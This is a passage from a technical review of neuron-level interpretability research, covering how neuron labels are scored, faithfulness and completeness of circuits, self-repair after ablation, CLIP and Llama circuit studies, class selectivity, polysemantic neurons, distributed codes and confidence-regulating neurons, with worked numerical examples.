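| Choose neurons at random | Showing only clear cases | Zhou and colleagues tested 100 random neurons. Xu and colleagues also chose randomly, but only from neurons that clearly belonged to one type. |
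| State how many neurons were searched | Hiding the failures | Xu and colleagues sorted all 352,256 neurons and reported how many fitted no type. |
| Score the whole activation range | Labels that fit only the strongest activations | Xu and colleagues used each neuron's top 20 image-text pairs, and Zhou and colleagues used pictures generated to activate it. Neither covers the whole range. |
| Test on data not used for choosing neurons or writing labels | Lucky matches | Zhao and colleagues chose culture-sensitive neurons with half of their questions and tested them with the other half. |
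| Compare with random neurons or directions | Mistaking a general pattern for something special | Zhao and colleagues ablated random neurons, and Ferrando and colleagues steered with a random direction. |

These are only a few papers, but they suggest that random comparisons are now fairly common and that scoring the whole range is less so. Stating how many neurons were searched takes only a few words and helps readers judge the results. For example, 23 clear neurons from a language-model circuit are much easier to judge if readers know that researchers picked them from 257.

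Random samples contain too few strong activations to score the whole range well. One solution is to sample images from several bands of activation, as Goh and colleagues did, and then weight each band by how common it is. Suppose that a label fits 90% of the images in the top band but 20% of those in a lower band, and that the top band contains 1% of the images that activate the neuron. The label's overall precision is then:

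0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.207

A researcher who looks only at the top band would think the label is right nine times in ten, when it is right about one time in five. The researcher would also need to check how many of the images that don't activate the neuron fit the label.

People who judge neurons can also be influenced by what they expect to see. In another part of their study, on sparse-autoencoder features, Zhou and colleagues showed six raters (four people and two AI models) sets of four pictures without revealing which method had produced them. The raters had to describe what the pictures had in common as well as give a score, so the researchers could check whether they had all seen the same thing. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how much an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs:

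usefulness = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

If people are right 80% of the time with an explanation and 60% without it, its usefulness is 0.2. Colin and colleagues made a similar comparison by repeating the forced-choice test with nearly uninformative images.

Automatic scores need a similar baseline. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons for which OpenAI had published GPT-4's descriptions and predictions. The average explanation score was 0.160. Chen then tried a rule that ignores the descriptions. OpenAI's files list the five texts that most activate each neuron before any others, and the rule predicts that the neuron is active on every word of those five. It scored 0.227 and did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

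GPT-4 didn't know which texts were the top ones, so it wasn't using this shortcut. But the result shows how much the choice of texts affects the score. Someone who can tell which texts activate a neuron, but not which words in them do, can score higher than GPT-4 did. A score of 0.160 is therefore weak evidence that a description identifies the right words.

The descriptions were still informative. When Chen used a different AI model, Jev, for the predictions, the average score was 0.197 with the correct descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Chen also found that a shortcut in the data doesn't necessarily affect the results. In another common test, a language model sees texts with some words marked and decides whether those words fit a description. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models, although it had to be told how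 many marks the non-matching texts carried. After Chen removed this clue, the rule did no better than chance, but the accuracy of the one original model Chen could retest hardly changed.

Chen recommends publishing, alongside every explanation score, the best score a rule can get without reading the description. Comparisons with random networks are useful for the same reason. Chen cites two studies from 2026 in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well with random language model weights, or with random directions as features, as they did when both the model and the features were trained.

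## How much of the model's computation can interpretable neurons account for?

A neuron can be labelled correctly and still have little effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers can estimate how much of that behaviour comes from a group of neurons, but the estimate depends heavily on the measure. It also depends on whether they test the neurons themselves or only the labels' descriptions of them.

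### Measuring a group's share

The simplest measure is accuracy kept, the model's accuracy with only the group working divided by its normal accuracy. Circuit studies usually report faithfulness, introduced earlier, often based on the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one.

A companion measure, completeness, reverses the test. Researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else:

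completeness = (score without the circuit − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

According to Arora and colleagues, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a high value means that the circuit is incomplete and the other neurons can do much of the task without it.

Here is an invented model that decides whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat:

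| Neurons left working | Gap in favour of the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 90% |
| Only the circuit | 8 | 85% |
| All except the circuit | 7 | 82% |
| None | 2 | 50% |

The accuracy kept is 85 ÷ 90 = 94%. Faithfulness is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.75, and completeness is (7 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.625. So the circuit can produce 75% of the behaviour on its own, but removing it reduces the behaviour by only 37.5%, because the other neurons can partly replace it. A paper could report either percentage as the circuit's share.

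Variance explained measures how well predictions match a neuron's real activations, without ablating anything. With x for the real activations, y for the predictions and x̄ for the real average, it is:

variance explained = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

In the earlier example of five words and a snow neuron, the squared errors add up to 27 and the squared differences from the average add up to 62, so the predictions explain 1 − 27 ÷ 62 = 56% of the variance. If the predictions are stretched and shifted to fit as well as possible, they explain 68%, which is the square of the correlation. Squaring LLaVA's highest average explanation score, 0.24, gives only about 6% of a neuron's variance.

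### Do the neurons suffice, or do their labels?

If 100 neurons produce a behaviour with a faithfulness of 1, the behaviour doesn't need the other neurons, but researchers may still not know what the 100 represent. To show that the neurons' labels account for the behaviour, researchers would have to replace each neuron's real activations with the ones its label predicts and check that the behaviour persists. Bills and colleagues did this for single neurons in GPT-2 XL with their ablation score, but this test is much rarer than ablation.

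A group of neurons can pass this test even if the label for each neuron is poor. Suppose the model adds up the activations of 100 neurons, each with a variance of 1, and they share a label that predicts 6% of each neuron's variance. The predictable parts rise and fall together, so their sum has a variance of 100² × 0.06 = 600. If the unpredictable parts are independent, they partly cancel out, and their sum has a variance of 100 × 0.94 = 94. The label then explains 600 ÷ 694 = 86% of the total variance. But if the unpredictable parts also rise and fall together, the label explains only 6%, the same as for one neuron. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from scores for individual neurons.

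### Three neurons per class

In one of the earliest attempts to account for CLIP's abilities with a few neurons, Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from CLIP's neurons. They limited it to about three neurons per class. The right class was among the classifier's five best guesses for 56.4% of photographs, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses.

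Many of the connections between neurons and classes made sense. A bird neuron counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and robins, and a string-instrument neuron counted as evidence for violins and banjos. The classes that shared a neuron roughly matched the groups in ImageNet's own hierarchy, although nobody had trained CLIP on that hierarchy.

This is good evidence that single neurons carry a lot of useful information, but weaker evidence about CLIP's own computation. CLIP normally classifies a photograph by comparing vectors, whereas Goh and colleagues trained new weights for this task. They also didn't limit the classifier to neurons they could interpret. At three neurons per class, it has about 3,000 connections, more than the 2,560 neurons in the layer they mainly studied, so most of the layer could be contributing to some class. Its 56.4% accuracy is also poor by modern standards,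 as they acknowledge.

CLIP can recognise San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers couldn't trace this ability to interpretable neurons. They found no neuron for the city, and when they calculated which neurons contributed to recognising it, they didn't get a sensible sum such as "California" plus "city". By contrast, they could write "bored" as "relaxed" plus "grumpy". The San Francisco example is an anecdote based on the researchers' own photographs, and they may have overlooked a neuron for the city. But it shows how a long list of interpretable neurons can leave out some of the model's abilities.

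### Why removing a neuron can mislead

A neuron in CLIP's image encoder can affect the output directly or through later layers. The direct effect is easy to calculate from what the neuron adds to the residual stream, but only what it adds to the class token can reach the output directly. Gandelsman and colleagues also point out that the direct effects of the MLP layers are nearly the same for every image, so they can do little to distinguish one image from another.

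Ablation should also capture a layer's effects through later layers, but self-repair interferes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance, namely its direct contribution to the score of the most likely next word and the fall in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

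In most layers, ablation did less damage than the layer's direct contribution suggests, even though it also removes information that later layers use. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the most likely word's score, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 2 points directly and later layers restore 70% of that, ablation lowers the score by only 0.6 points, which makes the layer look less than a third as important as it is.

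Researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause. They ablated whole layers, so their results don't show how often other neurons compensate for the loss of a single neuron. But Gandelsman and colleagues say that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so others compensate when one is missing.

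### Following a neuron's effect through attention

Gandelsman and colleagues' solution was to calculate one particular route by which a neuron affects the output, which they call its second-order effect. The neuron adds something to the residual stream at each image patch, a later attention layer copies some of it to the class token, and the last matrix converts it into part of the image's final vector. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and can look at different patches. The neuron's second-order effect on an image is:

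effect = Σ (aᵢ × Aᵢ) × (P V w_out)

The sum runs over all later attention heads and all image positions i. Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and Aᵢ is the share of the head's attention that the class token gives to that position. As before, w_out stands for the neuron's output weights. V is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and P is the encoder's last matrix.

Only the first bracket depends on the image. Suppose there is one later attention head, which gives 0.3 of its attention to a patch where the neuron's activation is 2 and 0.1 to a patch where the neuron's activation is 1. The first bracket is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7, so the neuron adds 0.7 times a fixed vector to the image's final vector.

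The researchers then replaced the second-order effects of every neuron in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 photographs. In ViT-B/32, a 12-layer version of CLIP, this hurt performance most in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most directly to the output. In a larger version, performance fell less, and the drop was spread more evenly across layers.

The accuracies given earlier, 29.6% without the second-order effects and 52.3% after ordinary ablation, are for layer 9. The 52.3% measures how well CLIP performs without these neurons, while the 29.6% indicates how much CLIP uses them along this one route when the model is intact, so neither number is simply the layer's true importance.

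Three further experiments describe the effects of single neurons:

- **They are rare.** The researchers kept a neuron's effect on the 100 images where it was largest, about 2% of the total, and replaced it with the average on all the others. Accuracy hardly changed. When they did the reverse, and removed the effect only from those 100 images, accuracy fell significantly.
- **They mostly point one way.** A neuron could push the final vector in a different direction for every image, because each attention head applies its own matrix. But when the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with a single direction, scaled up or down for each image, accuracy again hardly changed.
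- **Ablation hides this.** The best single direction explained 48.2% of the variance in second-order effects, but only 11% of the variance in the changes that ordinary ablation produces.

The measures also give very different results for a single direction, which explains about half of the variance in what the neurons do but keeps almost all of the accuracy. Much of the remaining variation apparently has little effect on which class CLIP chooses.

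A typical neuron rarely has a significant effect, but this doesn't make most neurons unimportant. A layer in this encoder has 3,072 neurons. If each has a significant effect on 2% of images, an average image depends on about 61 of them, and the set differs from image to image.

### How many words does a CLIP neuron need?

CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each neuron's direction in words. They started with either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 descriptions of images. For each neuron, a program picked a small set of these texts and gave each a positive or negative weight, so that the weighted sum of their vectors came close to the neuron's direction. Neuron 4 in layer 9, for example, got positive weights for "snowy", "frost" and "advent".

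They tried sets of 4 to 128 texts and replaced the neurons' real directions with the sums. With 128 texts per neuron, CLIP's accuracy came close to normal. Among these studies, this result comes closest to showing that descriptions can replace a whole layer of neurons, but that interpretation has three problems.

A description that needs 128 weighted phrases is very different from a single short concept. A neuron's top four texts usually matched the images on which it had the largest effects, but they often described unrelated things, such as a yacht and a convertible car.

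Second, 128 texts could describe many directions that have no meaning. This version of CLIP has a shared space with 512 dimensions. Any 128 independent vectors will, on average, capture a quarter (128 ÷ 512) of the squared length of a random direction, and a program that can choose the best 128 from tens of thousands will usually capture more. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show how much of the result depends on the neurons.

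Third, the texts replaced only the direction in which each neuron pushes the output. The real neuron still determined how strong the push was on each image. The experiment therefore tests whether the texts describe a neuron's effect, but not whether they can be used to predict when it will be active.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions predict CLIP's mistakes. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they found the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that most affect the choice between the two, and collected the words that these neurons link with deer. A language model worked the words into descriptions of scenes containing a dog, and an image generator drew the scenes. These are the numbers of pictures, out of 100, that fooled CLIP:

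| Picture of | Mistaken for | Words from the chosen neurons | Words from random neurons | Words CLIP considers similar to the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship | Car | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | Car | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The descriptions clearly contain real information about the neurons, since words from random neurons almost never worked. But CLIP still classified at least 77% of the pictures correctly in every case. The bird and frog result also varied too much between repeats to show a clear advantage over using similar words.

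The neurons did better in a test that combined their activations. For each class, the researchers took the 200 neurons whose directions best matched the class name, averaged their activations on each image patch, and used the averages to separate the object from its background. This method classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method based on attention heads. As in the example of 100 neurons with the same label, a group can track a concept well even if the individual neurons don't.

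These figures leave out two other ways a neuron can affect CLIP's output. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't measure how a neuron changes the attention patterns of later heads or the activations of later neurons.

### Two hundred neurons for one grammatical choice

The smallest neuron circuits come from language models. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for almost perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. Completeness was also nearly perfect, so the other neurons could hardly do the task without them.

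The sentences followed four templates. Some put a distracting noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and another 40 to test them.

To rank the neurons, they estimated each one's influence on the verb:

influence ≈ (activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × effect on the output per unit of activation

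The partner is the same sentence with the subject changed from plural to singular, or the reverse. They calculated the second factor on a simplified copy of the model, in which the nonlinear steps behave like multiplication. They then tested the chosen neurons by ablating them in the real model.

Circuit size depended heavily on the choice of unit and method. Earlier studies had looked at the MLP's output after it shrinks back to the width of the residual stream. Circuits made of those output values had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons. Neuron circuits were also larger with an older method of estimating influence. With a newer method, they were about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Some of the earlier evidence that neurons are a poor unit for explaining computation may therefore reflect how researchers took their measurements.

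But this result doesn't mean that Llama could write a sentence with 200 neurons. The researchers measured only the gap between two forms of the same verb, so the circuit just had to indicate whether the verb was singular or plural. They replaced the ablated neurons' activations with averages, which can preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The attention layers also kept working, because the circuits included only MLP neurons.

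### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues looked at meaning more directly with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires a model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next words, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. They then read automatic descriptions of the remaining 257 neurons and picked out 23 (9%) that seemed particularly meaningful.

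They sorted the 23 into groups named "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", matching the steps an earlier study found in a different model. They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, usually in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

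The researchers rescaled just one neuron, the most influential in the "say a capital" group, in 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital, for instance "Texas" instead of "Austin".

These experiments show that some interpretable neurons affect the answer. They don't show whether the 23 neurons could produce the answer alone, or how much the other 234 contributed. A neuron that changes the answer when researchers multiply its activation by −4 may contribute little at its normal activation.

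The groups' names also go beyond the automatic descriptions. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". Someone with only the descriptions might not have guessed what these neurons do in this question, but the researchers knew the question, the answer and the steps they expected to find.

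### Describing whole groups

The same team later automated this work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron in a circuit by which words in the prompt activated it and which next words it made more or less likely. A program groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write a description of each group. Other models then use the descriptions to predict these activations and effects, and the score is again the correlation between predicted and actual values.

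For eight groups from the state-capital questions, the average scores were:

| What the description predicts | Written by people | Written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in the prompt activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which next words the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Squaring these gives between 42% and 66% of the variance, far more than the 6% for a typical LLaVA neuron. But the comparison isn't fair, because these descriptions only have to work on a small set of very similar questions, where a label such as "Texas" rules out most alternatives. Each group's description was also the highest-scoring of several candidates. Still, the results suggest that descriptions can predict much of what a group does within one narrow task, even when its neurons would be hard to label across all text.

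*ADAG* also gives a reason labels for single neurons work so badly. It traced which earlier words caused the strongest activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama. The preceding eight words or word pieces explained an activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause was often further back, so a label based on the words around the strongest activation can miss it.

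### What carries over to models that see

LLaVA's language part started out as a text-only model, so similar circuits could exist there. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* offers some support by comparing the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5-Math, a text-only model built on the same language model. In at least one of the two models, 6,312 "neurons" mattered for every problem in a set of maths questions. Of these, 4,703 (74.5%) mattered in both models.

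But the paper counts any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, and most of the shared ones are in the attention layers. These help determine which positions a head attends to, and aren't neurons in the sense used here. High overlap is also to be expected between two models derived from the same earlier model.

Disabling the shared units reduced accuracy on a test of visual maths problems to zero in three models, while disabling random units reduced it less. The paper concludes that the shared units are necessary for reasoning and specific to it. However, the models may have stopped producing readable answers altogether, because many of the questions are multiple choice and a model that only reasoned badly would sometimes guess right.

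Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, studied MLP neurons in two vision-language models. They used four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in them, writing captions, and matching images to text. For each task, they first found the attention heads that mattered most. They then ranked the neurons by how much each one pushed the output towards the right answer, and how much of this push disappeared when they disrupted those heads. Finally, they removed the top 1% of neurons and measured performance on new images. The average losses, as a share of normal performance, were:

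| Neurons removed | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% that ranked highest | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| The 1% with the highest average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| A random 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

In LLaVA, 1% of the neurons is about 3,500. The loss was largest for questions about images, at 27.3%, which would lower LLaVA's accuracy from about 65% to 47%. Neurons that mattered for several tasks tended to be more important than those that mattered for one, especially if question answering was among the tasks.

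The middle row matters to anyone who studies top-activating examples, because the neurons that respond most strongly aren't necessarily the ones that affect the answer most. Its exact values are less certain, because three of the comparison methods have identical text-reading results in the two models, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

These losses don't show what the top 1% of neurons can do alone. The models still kept about 80% of their performance without them. Wang and colleagues also chose the neurons for their influence and didn't test whether each one had a clear meaning, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from interpretable neurons.

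Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, tested both necessity and sufficiency in three small vision-language models, using attention heads instead of neurons. They showed the models pairs of images with two objects in swapped positions and asked, for example, whether one object was to the left or right of the other. About 1% of the heads in the language part were necessary for these judgements, but no small set of heads was sufficient. By contrast, Llama's verb circuit was both necessary and sufficient. However, heads and neurons are too different for us to conclude that visual tasks in general need larger circuits.

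Stöhr and colleagues also ran the same model on an image and its swapped partner, copying the output of one head at a time from the first run to the second. In the language part, several heads could move the answer towards the one for the first image. In the image encoder, no single head had a noticeable effect, even though information about where the objects are can only reach the language part through the encoder. That information must pass through many heads at once, so adding up their individual effects would give a total close to zero.

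### Why there is no figure for a whole model

None of these results shows what share of a whole vision-language model's computation its interpretable neurons account for. The Llama circuits each cover one kind of question. Wang and colleagues study four tasks but do not examine what the neurons mean. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the neurons of an entire layer, but they use far more than one concept for each neuron and consider only one route from the neurons to the output.

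We also can't get a total by adding up small circuits. If every narrow skill used 200 of Llama's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons and no two skills shared any, about 2,300 skills would use them all. A model that writes in several languages, solves equations and answers questions about history must have far more skills than that. So almost every neuron could matter for something, even if each task uses only a tiny circuit.

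A direct measurement would start by testing every neuron for a meaning that predicts its activations on new inputs. Researchers would then ablate all the neurons that failed and measure faithfulness over a wide range of tasks. They would also need to ablate the neurons that passed instead, because overlap can make the two tests disagree. In the dog and cat example, the same circuit's share was 75% by one test and 37.5% by the other. To measure how much the labels explain, they would run the model again with every interpretable neuron's activations replaced by the ones its label predicts.

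## What do the neurons without a clear meaning do?

Researchers ablate neurons to test whether a model needs them. So far, they have sorted those neurons by properties that are easier to measure than meaning, such as how much a neuron prefers one class of image or how strongly it responds overall.

### Do clear preferences make a neuron important?

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each neuron's preference with a class selectivity index:

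selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron equally active on every class and 1 for a neuron active on only one class.

They then ablated neurons one at a time and compared the damage with each neuron's selectivity index. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating less selective neurons tended to do more damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, ablating highly selective neurons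 did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

Ablating single neurons is a weak test, because other neurons may do the same job. It also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

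loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The extra term penalises selective neurons when α is negative and rewards them when α is positive. Without this term, a ResNet18 classifier had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Accuracy rose to 53.60% when the penalty reduced selectivity to 0.22, then returned to about its original level when selectivity fell to 0.12. Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%.

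Training could have reduced the penalty by moving selectivity from single neurons to weighted combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination in each layer and found that its selectivity had fallen too, except in the last two layers they examined.

These results show that a classifier can work without neurons that strongly prefer particular classes, but a neuron can have a clear meaning without such a preference. A neuron that responds to stripes would be active on zebras, tigers and deckchairs, so its class selectivity would be low even though it would be easy to describe. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't test selectivity for such features.

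### Evidence that selective neurons do matter

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a problem with comparing neurons from different layers. Here is an invented example of it:

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Damage from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

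Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more. But if we ignore the layers, the two least selective neurons seem to be the most important. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues studied small networks trained on digits, clothing and photographs. Neurons in the first layer tended to detect general features that did little to distinguish the classes, but later layers depended on them. Neurons in deeper layers were more selective, but many were redundant. When the researchers ablated growing groups of neurons within each layer, removing the most selective ones generally did more damage than removing random ones.

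Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the 2018 results, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, may also help explain the results. Morcos's team used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found that selectivity was only weakly related to importance in networks that had it.

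Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. According to Amjad and colleagues, Bolei Zhou's team chose the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a particular type of scene. Ablating them reduced the network's ability to detect that type of scene by more than 40% on average. However, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review, reports that even damage to the worst-affected class correlates only weakly with selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

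So these classifiers needed many neurons without a strong class preference, especially in their early layers, where later neurons build on what they detect.

### Removing LLaVA's "unknown" neurons

Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test on LLaVA, a generative vision-language model. They removed the neurons they had classed as "unknown" from its language part, asked the model questions about 1,000 images, and had GPT-4 mark the answers. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The complete model answered 65.6% of the questions correctly.

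| Minimum probability of being "unknown" | Share of neurons removed | Accuracy without the "unknown" neurons | Accuracy without random neurons | "Unknown" loss ÷ random loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2% | 64.1% | 62.9% | 56% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 61.3% | 57.7% | 54% |
| 70% | 10.2% | 60.3% | 55.9% | 55% |
| 60% | 14.6% | 58.9% | 54.3% | 59% |

In the last row, removing "unknown" neurons lowered the score by 6.7 points (from 65.6 to 58.9), and removing random ones lowered it by 11.3 points (from 65.6 to 54.3). The loss from removing "unknown" neurons was therefore 59% of the loss from removing random ones, and it was more than half at every level of pruning. That is a lot for neurons that Xu and colleagues suspected of being redundant, although they emphasise that these neurons matter less than random ones.

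The "unknown" neurons are weakly active but may still have meanings. Removing a weakly active neuron usually changes the residual stream less, whatever the neuron means, so the comparison with random neurons may reflect weak activity rather than a lack of meaning. The unknown and random neurons may also come from different layers, since the researchers describe matching only the number of neurons. A better test of meaning would compare neurons with high and low explanation scores within the same layer and at similar average activations.

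### Several concepts packed together

The pruning test shows that neurons without an obvious meaning can matter, but it doesn't show what they do. Some of them may have several meanings, which superposition would produce. In the sample of 50 CLIP neurons, 18% had several meanings, three times as many as the researchers couldn't interpret at all.

In CLIP, the concepts that share a neuron often seem to be connected. Goh and colleagues found one neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group look alike, but each neuron also responds to other things related to those words. They call these neurons "conjoined".

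They suggest three explanations. The neuron may have formed early in training, when CLIP couldn't yet distinguish the words. CLIP may still confuse them in some cases, such as when the letters are very large. Or sharing a neuron between similar words may be an efficient way to store them. They also couldn't rule out coincidence, since two concepts can resemble each other in many ways. One could check this by listing the concepts for many polysemantic neurons, shuffling the concepts between neurons, and seeing whether similar spellings within a neuron become less common.

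A neuron that seems to have two meanings may instead respond to something they share. Goh and colleagues discuss a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cars and cats' heads, which could be because headlights look like eyes. Feature visualisation made this explanation unlikely, because it produced a whole cat's head with whiskers, as well as the metal and corners of a car.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) offer an automatic test for polysemantic neurons. Their index multiplies three scores: how cleanly a neuron's top images separate into groups, how well the groups match labelled categories, and how different the groups' meanings are according to CLIP. They calibrate each score against chance. Because the scores are multiplied, one low score makes the index low. A neuron whose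 top images form two neat groups with nearly the same meaning might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an index of only 0.08, so it wouldn't count as polysemantic. However, the index uses only the top images, so it could miss a second concept that activates the neuron more weakly.

### Concepts people have no word for

A neuron may also respond consistently to something that people don't usually name. CLIP's "-ing" neuron is a mild example. According to Goh and colleagues, its activation roughly depends on how many letters one would have to add, remove or change to turn a piece of text into "-ing". The rule is precise, but few people would guess it from the neuron's top images. Neurons in the middle layers of image classifiers can be even harder to describe. Barrett and colleagues show feature visualisations from these layers that are complex textures with no obvious name.

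Sometimes a word for what a neuron responds to exists, but the researcher doesn't know it. When Goh and colleagues visualised a neuron for South Africa, the image contained the word "Imbewu", which they then learned is a South African television drama. The same version of CLIP has three neurons for different parts of Africa. They suspected these differ in interesting ways, but felt they lacked the cultural knowledge to say how. Judges from those regions might have found clearer meanings.

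The forced-choice test described earlier can help identify unnamed concepts, because participants only have to pick an image, not describe it. If people reliably pick the right image for a neuron but every written description predicts the neuron's activity badly, they have probably noticed something the descriptions left out. There may still be a word for it that the writer of the descriptions missed. The test would also fail for a concept so unfamiliar that people can't recognise it even from examples.

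### Parts of a distributed code

Some neurons may have no meaning individually because the information is in the combination. Amjad and colleagues give an example based on the logical operation "exclusive or". In this version of it, two neurons are each either on (1) or off (0), and the image shows a dog when exactly one of them is on:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cat |
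| 1 | 1 | Cat |
| 0 | 1 | Dog |
| 1 | 0 | Dog |

If the four cases are equally common, each neuron is on for half of the cats and half of the dogs. Its class selectivity is 0, and its top-activating images would be a mix of cats and dogs. But the two neurons together always identify the animal. If a researcher ablates neuron 2 by setting it to zero, the answers in the second and third rows become wrong, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. So a neuron can be essential even if it looks meaningless in every test that examines it alone.

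Real networks may contain codes like this. In the first layer of a network trained on small photographs, Amjad and colleagues found neurons whose activations varied a lot from image to image but individually carried little information about the class. They believe these neurons are informative mainly in combination, though they didn't measure this directly. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to be less selective, and these also classified well even though single neurons carried little information about the class.

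Barrett and colleagues describe similar findings from neuroscience, where brain cells with no clear preference often carry a lot of information about a task when researchers analyse them as a group. They also cite a 2016 study of artificial networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Groups of neurons in different networks represented overlapping information, even where individual neurons had no counterpart in the other network. This suggests that the information a layer represents often varies less between training runs than how the layer divides that information among its neurons.

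A researcher can test for a distributed code by training a small classifier to identify a concept from a group of neurons, then comparing its accuracy on new images with that of the best single neuron. The classifier must be able to combine neurons nonlinearly, because no weighted sum of the two neurons in the table separates cats from dogs. Higher accuracy from the group would show only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, the researcher would need to alter the group's activations and check that the model's answer changes as predicted.

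### Controlling the model's confidence

All the explanations so far assume that a neuron's meaning lies in what activates it, but some neurons are easier to understand from their effect on the output. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which change how confident a language model is without changing much which word it prefers. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next words.)

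These neurons work through normalisation, a step that rescales the final vector in the residual stream just before the model converts it into a score for each word. In a simplified example, suppose the vector is (3, 4, 0). The model divides it by its length, and the scores of two words are ten times the first two coordinates of the result. No word's score depends directly on the third coordinate. An entropy neuron then adds 12 to it:

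| Final vector | Length | Score of word 1 | Score of word 2 | Probability of word 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 68% |

The neuron makes the vector longer, so the normalisation step shrinks the other coordinates more. This moves the scores closer together, so the model's top answer stays the same but gets a lower probability.

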